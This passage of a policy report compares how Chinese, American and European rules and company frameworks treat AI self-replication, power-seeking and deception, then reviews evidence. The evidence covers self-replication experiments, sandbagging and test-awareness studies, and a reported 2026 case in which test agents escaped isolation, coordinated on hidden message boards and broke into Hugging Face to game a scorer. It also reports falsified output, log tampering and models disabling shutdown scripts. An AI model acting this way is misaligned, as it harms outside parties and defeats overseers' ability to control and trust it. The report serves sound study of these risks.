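The organisers' more modest plan was for a UN resolution welcoming red lines, or for a group of willing states to open treaty talks. The Call for Control comes closest to either. Its signatories are a group of willing states, and they want an institution capable of verification. But they only asked UN members to explore the idea, and they did not specify a prohibition for the institution to verify. In Paris, governments and companies made commitments about testing and reporting, which are not red lines but could later support one.

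The American government has given the fullest reasons for going no further. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen he was open to "reasonable" rules, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent described Chinese models as dangerous and a source of cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On that view, limiting the most capable American systems would make the country less safe unless China kept to the same limit and Washington could verify it.

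China has been less direct, and the reports on the Call for Control and the Paris Call give no Chinese explanation for its absence. Its general position, set out in the 2023 initiative, is that the UN should be central to AI governance and that countries should not form exclusive groups that hold back others' development. This would explain a reluctance to join a text drafted by a few mostly Western leaders, but not why China hasn't proposed the scientists' prohibitions itself, at the UN or in the organisation it is founding in Shanghai.

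Britain objected in 2025 that the Paris text was too weak on security, and it accepted the 2026 Paris Call, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The governments behind the Call for Control worry that oversight could widen the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that don't. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country wanted to use AI effectively while guarding against risks that cross borders, and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Signatories such as Singapore could not bind the American and Chinese developers of frontier systems even if they agreed on a list of red lines.

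Few scheduled meetings could change the outcome before the deadline. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the military understanding in writing or define what counts as an AI incident. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance is not until May 2027.

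## Do national rules and company policies separate safety from political values?

If people with conflicting politics share a core of safety requirements, Chinese and Western rules should be similar on self-replication, power-seeking and deception but differ on political content. Domestic rules are a useful test of this because governments and companies write them mainly for their own purposes, without needing a foreign partner to agree to the wording.

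The prediction fits the wording of national rules and company policies fairly well, but it fits their legal force less well. Official Chinese guidance, the European code of practice and several company frameworks now describe similar dangers from systems that escape control. But China's rules on political content are binding, while most of what it has published on loss of control is advice.

### The meanings of anquan

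The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses "AI safety" for protecting people from accidents and misuse, and "AI security" for protecting AI systems from attack and theft. Where a Chinese text is ambiguous, Concordia AI translates the term as "AI safety/security".

*Anquan* also has a political sense. Xi Jinping's "holistic" concept of national security, which he introduced in 2014, makes political security its foundation, including the rule of the Communist Party. So in official usage, a chatbot that criticises the party can be an *anquan* problem, just as one that leaks personal data is. In 2024 Concordia AI found that several influential Chinese industry associations had set up projects on AI *anquan*, but that the projects mostly dealt with content and data security. Counting Chinese documents about AI *anquan*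 would therefore exaggerate the attention that self-replication or deception receives.

### China's binding rules on content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Services must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article bans discrimination and violent or obscene material, so it mixes political prohibitions with ones that most governments would accept.

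The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The content rules therefore cover only what a company provides to users, but a model could copy itself or mislead its testers long before release.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, turned the content duty into a test in early 2024. A provider must sample at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, so that a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

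In 2024, the TC260 document set a numerical test for political content. It also told providers to watch for longer-term risks, including systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but set no pass mark for these. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the document also mentioned chemical and biological weapons, and that TC260 removed this reference from a later draft.

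### Loss of control in China's safety frameworks

TC260 has published a non-binding AI safety governance framework each September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and AI regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the 2024 version a governance "toolbox" and describes the regulator as cautious about issuing new binding law.

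The early versions presented loss of control as a future possibility. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2024 text did not rule out AI one day obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Framework 2.0, from 2025, added a sudden "leap" in intelligence as the trigger. In the translation China Daily published, such systems could create risks of "vying with humanity for control". The passage mentions self-replication and power-seeking but not deception.

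*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines where Framework 2.0 places this danger. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including political content, job losses, terrorists' access to weapons knowledge and the misuse of open models. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and requires people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

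Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. The committee released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and had turned parts of the 2024 version into draft standards within months. This makes the passages on loss of control better evidence of official concern than a speech at a foreign summit. But Sheehan and Singer also found that controlling politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expected that to continue.

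Framework 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now lists several of the scientists' concerns as flaws inherent in AI models. To complete a task, a model may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The committee also warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and says people should watch whether the pace exceeds their ability to control it.

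A box in the framework summarises reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts and kept working, performed badly on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems to raise their scores. American companies and researchers have reported all three, so Chinese officials seem to be drawing on much the same evidence as their Western counterparts.

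Framework 3.0 also shows how broadly China defines safety risks. Its list of inherent flaws includes foreign export controls, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, points out that the framework also covers threats to the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. It concludes that China fears technology escaping the order of state and society, while the United States fears it escaping human control. That contrast is too simple, since TC260 plainly worries about both, but an American negotiator could accept the passage on deceiving evaluators and would reject the one on export controls.

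Some of this advice is becoming binding. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and says users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the world's first. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

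It is unclear how much priority Beijing gives to loss of control. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk from artificial general intelligence but ranked it medium to low because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter. Framework 3.0 still calls promoting innovation the "first priority", though it also says development and safety deserve equal weight.

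### American and European rules

The United States also regulates the political output of AI, but only in language models that federal agencies buy. An order Donald Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. Vendors can comply partly by disclosing the instructions and specifications that shape their models.

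The Chinese measures reach much further than the American order. A company that breaks the Chinese rules cannot lawfully serve the public, while one that ignores the American order loses government business but can still sell the same model to everyone else. In both cases, the state decides which opinions count as defects. An administration with other views could keep the word "neutrality" and choose a different example of bias.

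The order does not address loss of control. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, promotes research into controlling AI systems but sets no limit on what a system may do. The closest American law to the scientists' red lines is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report when a model uses deception to defeat their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Beijing statement's narrow clause on deception covers similar behaviour, but it forbids developing a system capable of it rather than requiring developers to report it.

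The European Union comes closest to naming all three behaviours. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models and singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A framework document hosted by METR (2025) uses the code's definition of loss of control, people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources.

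METR describes, in a later version of the document, how a company following the code's approach assesses a model against tiers of risk, allows a margin for uncertainty and then decides whether to go ahead. The tiers are capability thresholds, not red lines. The AI Act itself contains the outright prohibitions, which concern people's use of AI, such as social scoring.

### What the document comparison found

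Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American documents. In April 2024 they collected 44, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line, extracted 430 passages and assigned each to types of risk or governance. Two authors then separately judged how much the two countries' documents overlapped on each type and settled disagreements by discussion.

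An overlap counted as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor transparency for users; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; poor explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
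| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on ordinary product quality and moderate on "dangerous capabilities", the category where the three behaviours mostly fell. The shared-core hypothesis does not predict this pattern. The researchers found some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but American documents discussed these far more.

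The two sides also classified the same danger differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for help with hazardous chemicals as part of "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. American documents focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already do. A model with a filter that blocks the topic might pass the Chinese test, but that would not show how much it could add to a weapon-maker's abilities.

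The study is a limited test of the hypothesis. Its list of risks has no category for political content, so it could not measure divergence there. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive documents, many from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from Chinese companies. The team did not calculate how often its coders agreed. Siddiqui worked at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, although the team left joint international declarations out of the sample. All the documents predate China's first safety framework, so the finding that the three behaviours received little attention in China is out of date.

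### Company frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, let each company choose which severe risks its published framework would cover. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only signatory from mainland China at the time, and it later signed the Global Call.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published such policies before the 2026 revisions. They include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no company from mainland China. Signing the Seoul commitments was therefore weak evidence that a company would adopt its own red lines or even thresholds.

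In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of promises through the country's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. The promises resemble Western ones on testing and security, but they include no thresholds for replication, power-seeking or deception.

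The Chinese document closest to the scientists' list came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which published a risk management framework in 2025. Red lines in it mark intolerable levels of risk, and "yellow lines" give early warning. The laboratory has used it to assess seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
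- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

Political opinion is not among them, which shows that Chinese researchers can write a safety framework that leaves out the party's content rules.

Among American developers, Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" that set off an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, adds a level for harmful manipulation and extends the treatment of models that might undermine human control. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a threshold for self-improvement and puts replication and deliberate underperformance in a category the company is still studying. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, and the version that took effect in February 2026 concentrates on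 automated research and sabotage.

| Document | Replication and self-improvement | Power-seeking | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 frameworks, 2025 and 2026 | Copying as a future scenario; warning about recursive improvement | Unauthorised permissions and resources; seeking outside power | Deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities |
| EU code, 2025 | Both named as sources of loss of control | Named as a source of loss of control | Named as a source of loss of control |
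| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Separate areas for each | No separate area | Separate area |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Threshold for automated research | Partly covered by sabotage | Partly covered by sabotage |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Threshold for self-improvement; replication under study | None | Deliberate underperformance under study |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold for automated research | Partly covered by undermining control | Covered where a model could evade oversight |

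The companies agree most about AI systems that do AI research, perhaps because they can measure progress towards this internally. None of the three American developers has a threshold for power-seeking itself. TC260 and the EU name power-seeking more directly, but they do so in warnings, which are easier to write than tests.

Companies also differ in how much outsiders can check. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policies to protect whistleblowers. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai removed a public list of software weaknesses that its model had found, and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Two companies could therefore set the same limit on deception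 while only one lets outside researchers see its test results.

### Political differences between models

Experiments on the models confirm the political half of the prediction. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. Models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused about a third of the questions, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. The gap remained when they asked in English, which suggests that Chinese-language training text does not fully explain it.

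Models also differ in ways less visible than refusals. Maarten Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, had more than a dozen models describe several thousand political figures, then asked each model to rate how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with the language of the question and the developer's region. Western models also differed from one another, so the experiment does not show that Western models are neutral and Chinese ones political.

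Neither experiment measured whether the models would copy themselves, take access they were not given or mislead a tester. The best evidence on those behaviors comes from incidents, in which Chinese and American models resemble each other more closely. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a British test environment, a month after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two models can therefore disagree about Taiwan and still pose much the same control problem for their developers.

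The US government has itself mixed safety with political values. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models for performance, security and political content. The models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American reference models, and agents built on them were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions. The security finding would concern any buyer, including Chinese ones, but publishing it beside the political finding makes it easier for Beijing to dismiss the whole evaluation as politics.

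### Where the boundary holds and where it fails

Safety is easiest to separate from political values in rules about how a system behaves toward the people who run it. Whether a model copied its files to an unapproved server or hid an ability during a test does not depend on what it would say about the Communist Party. TC260's account of models that disable their shutdown scripts could appear almost unchanged in a Californian incident report.

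Manipulation is harder to separate from political values. The EU code warns that it could undermine democratic processes, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that Chinese rules have long paid special attention to algorithms able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. The EU and China both fear AI that can sway a large population, but they would disagree about a system that persuaded a million Chinese citizens to demand elections. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025 and now handles it through its usage rules, whereas Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list five months later, so even American companies disagree on whether it belongs among the safety risks.

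Deception causes a related difficulty. If a developer trains a model to give a false account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the model is deceiving its users. This does not breach the Beijing clause, and the Chinese signers probably would not have accepted the clause if it had covered such lies. It is an open question whether training a model to conceal political facts also makes it more likely to conceal things from its testers. If it does, a content rule would weaken a safety rule that the same government supports.

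Tools for human control can serve both safety and censorship. The one-click switch in Framework 2.0 would stop an agent that is copying itself, and a regulator could also use it to stop a service that spreads forbidden news.

Finally, the two goals share staff, tests and vocabulary. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose risk framework leaves out political opinion, also produced FLAMES, a benchmark that tests for ordinary harmlessness together with Chinese values such as harmony. A Concordia AI survey lists FLAMES among Chinese work on value alignment and also includes a Tianjin University benchmark that tests models for power-seeking. A Western laboratory could use the Tianjin test unchanged, but before using FLAMES it would have to decide which questions measure harm and which measure agreement with the Chinese state.

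## Have AI systems already done what the statements prohibit?

AI systems have crossed two of the three lines in the Beijing statement, as worded. In laboratory tests, some models that anyone can download have copied themselves to another machine without help. This breaches the replication clause, which covers what a system is able to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which breaches the power clause on most readings of "unduly". There is plenty of evidence that AI systems have attempted deception, but it cannot settle whether any system can mislead its makers "consistently".

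### Self-replication at Fudan University

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had crossed one of the red lines. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports tests of two models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The researchers connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and did not intervene after that. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end and did not depend on the original. Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five.

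Neither model refused, and the failures came from incompetence. In one, the system shut down the server running its own model while trying to clear a fault. For safety, the team collected these figures on a single isolated machine, which ran both the originals and the copies. In earlier trials, smaller compressed versions of the same models had copied themselves to a second computer on a local network.

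Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) published a larger study in March, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 models with ten trials each. This time the agent had to log in to a service that allocated a second virtual machine, move its own files there, install missing software and start the copy, which then had to answer a researcher's greeting. The larger models had two hours and the smaller ones forty minutes. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once, and two succeeded in seven of their ten trials.

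Models with higher scores on a general ability test tended to replicate more often (a correlation of 0.69). The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good personal computer. The paper gives that model's success rate as 10 per cent in the introduction and 30 per cent in the results, which would be one or three successes in ten trials. The discrepancy does not affect the count of eleven successful models.

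In these trials a person had asked for the copy, but the team also described one case in which nobody had. The team gave a Qwen system a file announcing that a new version would replace it and that the old one would shut down permanently. They told it to analyse the file and "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and it copied itself to a new server. This is the closest the Fudan work comes to an unauthorised copy, but it is a single reported case, and an instruction to keep the system running is close to a request for one.

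### Why British tests gave a different answer

A month after the second Fudan paper, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, published *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues. They divided self-replication into the abilities a system would need outside a laboratory: obtaining money and computing power, getting model weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. They concluded that the five frontier models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many component tasks and were improving quickly.

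| | Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | RepliBench, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One task from start to finish | 86 tasks in 20 families |
| Models | 32 with public weights | 5 frontier models |
| Weights to be copied | The system's own, in a folder it could read | In some tasks, weights on a protected server |
| Second machine | Login details supplied in the instructions | In some tasks, the agent had to obtain one |
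| How long the copy had to last | Until it answered a greeting | In some tasks, for long periods |
| Main result | 11 models succeeded at least once in ten trials | The best model had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts in 15 families |

The results are compatible. The Fudan team defined self-replication as making a copy on a device that the system "has access to", and its experiment showed that a system can do this. RepliBench, the British researchers' test, also covered the work of gaining access. The models struggled with that part, particularly with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

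OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested component skills and reported minimal risk. Pan and colleagues had another explanation for why these tests had found less than theirs. The Fudan team argued that the tests failed to draw out everything the models could do, and that the companies had published too little about the software around the models for anyone to check. The criticism about transparency was fair, and the team released its own design. But the developers' tests also used different tasks. In some of them, the model had to install a small model made by another company, while the Fudan systems had to install themselves.

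In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to self-replicate spontaneously.

In February 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduced a test closer to the situation that worries the signers. The agent must keep an AI service running under changing demand while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down to save resources. The laboratory's earlier version let an agent meet demand by expanding the service where it was, so the new version puts more pressure on the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The new test also doesn't depend on an order to replicate.

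The eleven Fudan systems crossed the line set by the Beijing clause, which concerns what a system could do without approval or assistance. The researchers' request counts as approval of those particular copies, and the login details could loosely be called "assistance". But anyone who downloads one of these models can give it access to its own files and to a second machine.

This evidence cannot settle the question for commercial models such as OpenAI's, because the developer's security protects their weights. Stuart Russell, one of the Beijing signers, has proposed a test that would avoid this difficulty. In a 2024 text that Pan and colleagues quote, he wanted to forbid attempts, "successful or otherwise", because they show unacceptable intent. By that standard, the ordinary Fudan trials would not count, because the system was following instructions, and only the upgrade case would come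 close to counting.

### Power-seeking and the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

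OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the behaviour that led to the attack began two months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service and closed a known weakness. By 8 July, the agents had restored their message board and internet access.

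The agents then obtained login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one, and took credentials for the internal messaging system and a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator rights over a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

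METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote while working. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. One experimental OpenAI model carried out most of the attack.

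The agents' motive was to cheat on the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Most agents soon found the hidden answer by a shortcut. But they had read that the automatic scorer might also check how they had found it, and the reason they most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by breaking in.

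The agents crossed the line, because this was an undue increase in power by the standards of permission, need and law. They had no permission to control another company's servers, their tasks did not require it, and a person who did the same would be breaking the law in most countries. Their access could be excused only if judged by its effect, since it was brief and OpenAI ended it. Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls the access "a clear instance of unauthorized resource acquisition".

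The clause does not require malice, so it can cover agents that only wanted to finish their tests. This probably describes many of them. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One agent, in its written reasoning, described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

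Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators studied only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the Hugging Face attack, not the effectiveness of safeguards or the extent of the damage. Almost all their data covered a single week, although the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and their break-in at OpenAI continued after 13 July. OpenAI supplied the transcripts but did not pay for the work. The scale of the incident therefore remains uncertain, but Hugging Face's independent discovery of the intrusion confirms that it happened.

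### Deception in tests and in models' reasoning

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for scheming, published the fullest controlled study of deception in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues ran 26 kinds of test that gave the models a reason to hide something. They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 13 per cent of cases.

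One test resembles the situation in the Beijing clause. In it, o3 came across a document implying that a high chemistry score would prevent its release, and in some runs it then deliberately answered questions wrongly. Ordinary chemistry questions are a poor measure of whether a model can help make weapons, but a model could deliberately do badly on a test of weapons skill in the same way.

The researchers then trained the model to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell to 0.4 per cent. Part of the fall may have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested. It deceived less when the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, and more when they removed that awareness. A developer therefore cannot tell from the lower figure how much better the model would behave in real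 use.

Written reasoning is the best evidence available on a model's intentions, and the July 2026 investigations relied on it heavily. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that both cheating by probing the test infrastructure and severe unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. It identified these trends only after it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its automated monitoring for such behaviour. The agents had often written their plans down plainly, but the company did not recognise what the plans meant in time.

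Greenblatt reports that agents put a good deal of effort into making their cheating look legitimate. More than 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of those studied, contained deliberately falsified command output, though all of these were experiments that a reader could easily spot. Agents also tried to alter the logs, but the investigators saw no case in which they changed the transcripts. The agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and mostly targeted the automatic scorer. One of the worst examples was an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

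Deceiving a scorer can still mislead designers, because they use its results to judge what a model can do. If the cheating had worked, OpenAI would have credited its models with solving hacking problems that they had not solved as intended. It would then have misjudged their capacity for cyberattacks, another red line, although the test would have made them look more dangerous than they had shown themselves to be.

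No one can determine whether any system has crossed the deception line. The clause covers only systems that can mislead their designers or regulators "consistently", and somebody discovered every documented case. A system that fully met the description would leave a record much like an honest system's. Covert action in 13 per cent of cases is far from consistent, and the agents in July wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI's staff did misunderstand their models for about two months, but part of the reason was ordinary. A team had noticed the message board and some internet access in late May, and the people leading the security response in July did not know how important this was.

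### The international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, five months before the attack. More than 100 experts wrote it, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments and international organisations. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to. Yi Zeng, China's nominee for the first edition, later signed the Global Call.

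The preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel, in July 2026, found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. Rudaw reported that the panel also found that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* quotes Bengio on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years to serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The two members from China are Wang Jian, the engineer who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai AI Research Institute, which also signed the Global Call.

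On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, Bengio says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system when three conditions hold: its goal is misaligned, it is skilled enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to act. He says all three came together during the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". Misalignment here means that a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its users intend.

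The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not call the incident a loss of control. In its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel described the attack as a warning of "one possible route" to losing control, and wrote that OpenAI's success in stopping it does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. Its facts come from the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research, so it adds interpretation but no separate evidence about the July incident.

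*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) challenges the panel's independence, reporting close ties between the panel and donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The article is based on Byline Times' own investigation. The panel's brief reflects poorly on OpenAI, but a critic who suspects AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products might still see it as consistent with those ties.

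The findings also reached Chinese readers through Xinhua, the state news agency. Its *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) repeated the panel's warning that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The article presented this as a general problem with AI agents, not only as an American failure.

### Engineering failure or misaligned goals

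Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, disagrees with both of them about how dangerous AI is. He has argued for years that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. They said humans got that drive from evolution, and nobody needs to build it into a machine. On that view, a break-in by AI agents is a design failure to be fixed with better design.

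Much of what happened in July fits this view. OpenAI ran powerful agents with reduced safeguards, let supposedly isolated agents share a software service, and rewarded models in training for the kind of probing they later used in the attack. The UN panel itself says the "immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked".

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to companies describing the agents as rogue, autonomous or misaligned, because investigators who concentrate on the behaviour of models may neglect the decisions of managers. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident. If these inquiries blame the agents, they could end up supporting OpenAI's defence.

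The UN panel replies that some failures get worse as engineering improves. Greater competence reduces mistakes caused by lack of skill, but it also makes a system with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively, as the brief explains in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. OpenAI's own technical report treats the attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

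The events of early July offer some support for the panel. OpenAI repaired the shared service, and within days the agents had found ways around the repairs. But the people who made the repairs did not know that agents were using the service to communicate, so this was a weak test of whether informed engineers could have contained the agents.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Someone who calls the attack an engineering failure can accept that the training produced agents with bad goals, since training is also engineering. LeCun has long wanted systems with guardrails built into their design, and the Shanghai signers asked for research on much the same thing. The two sides disagree about whether developers will know how to build such systems soon enough. The Beijing clause applies either way, because an agent that takes over another company's server has gained power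 unduly whether the cause was a strange goal or a careless manager.

### What the signatories did after the claims

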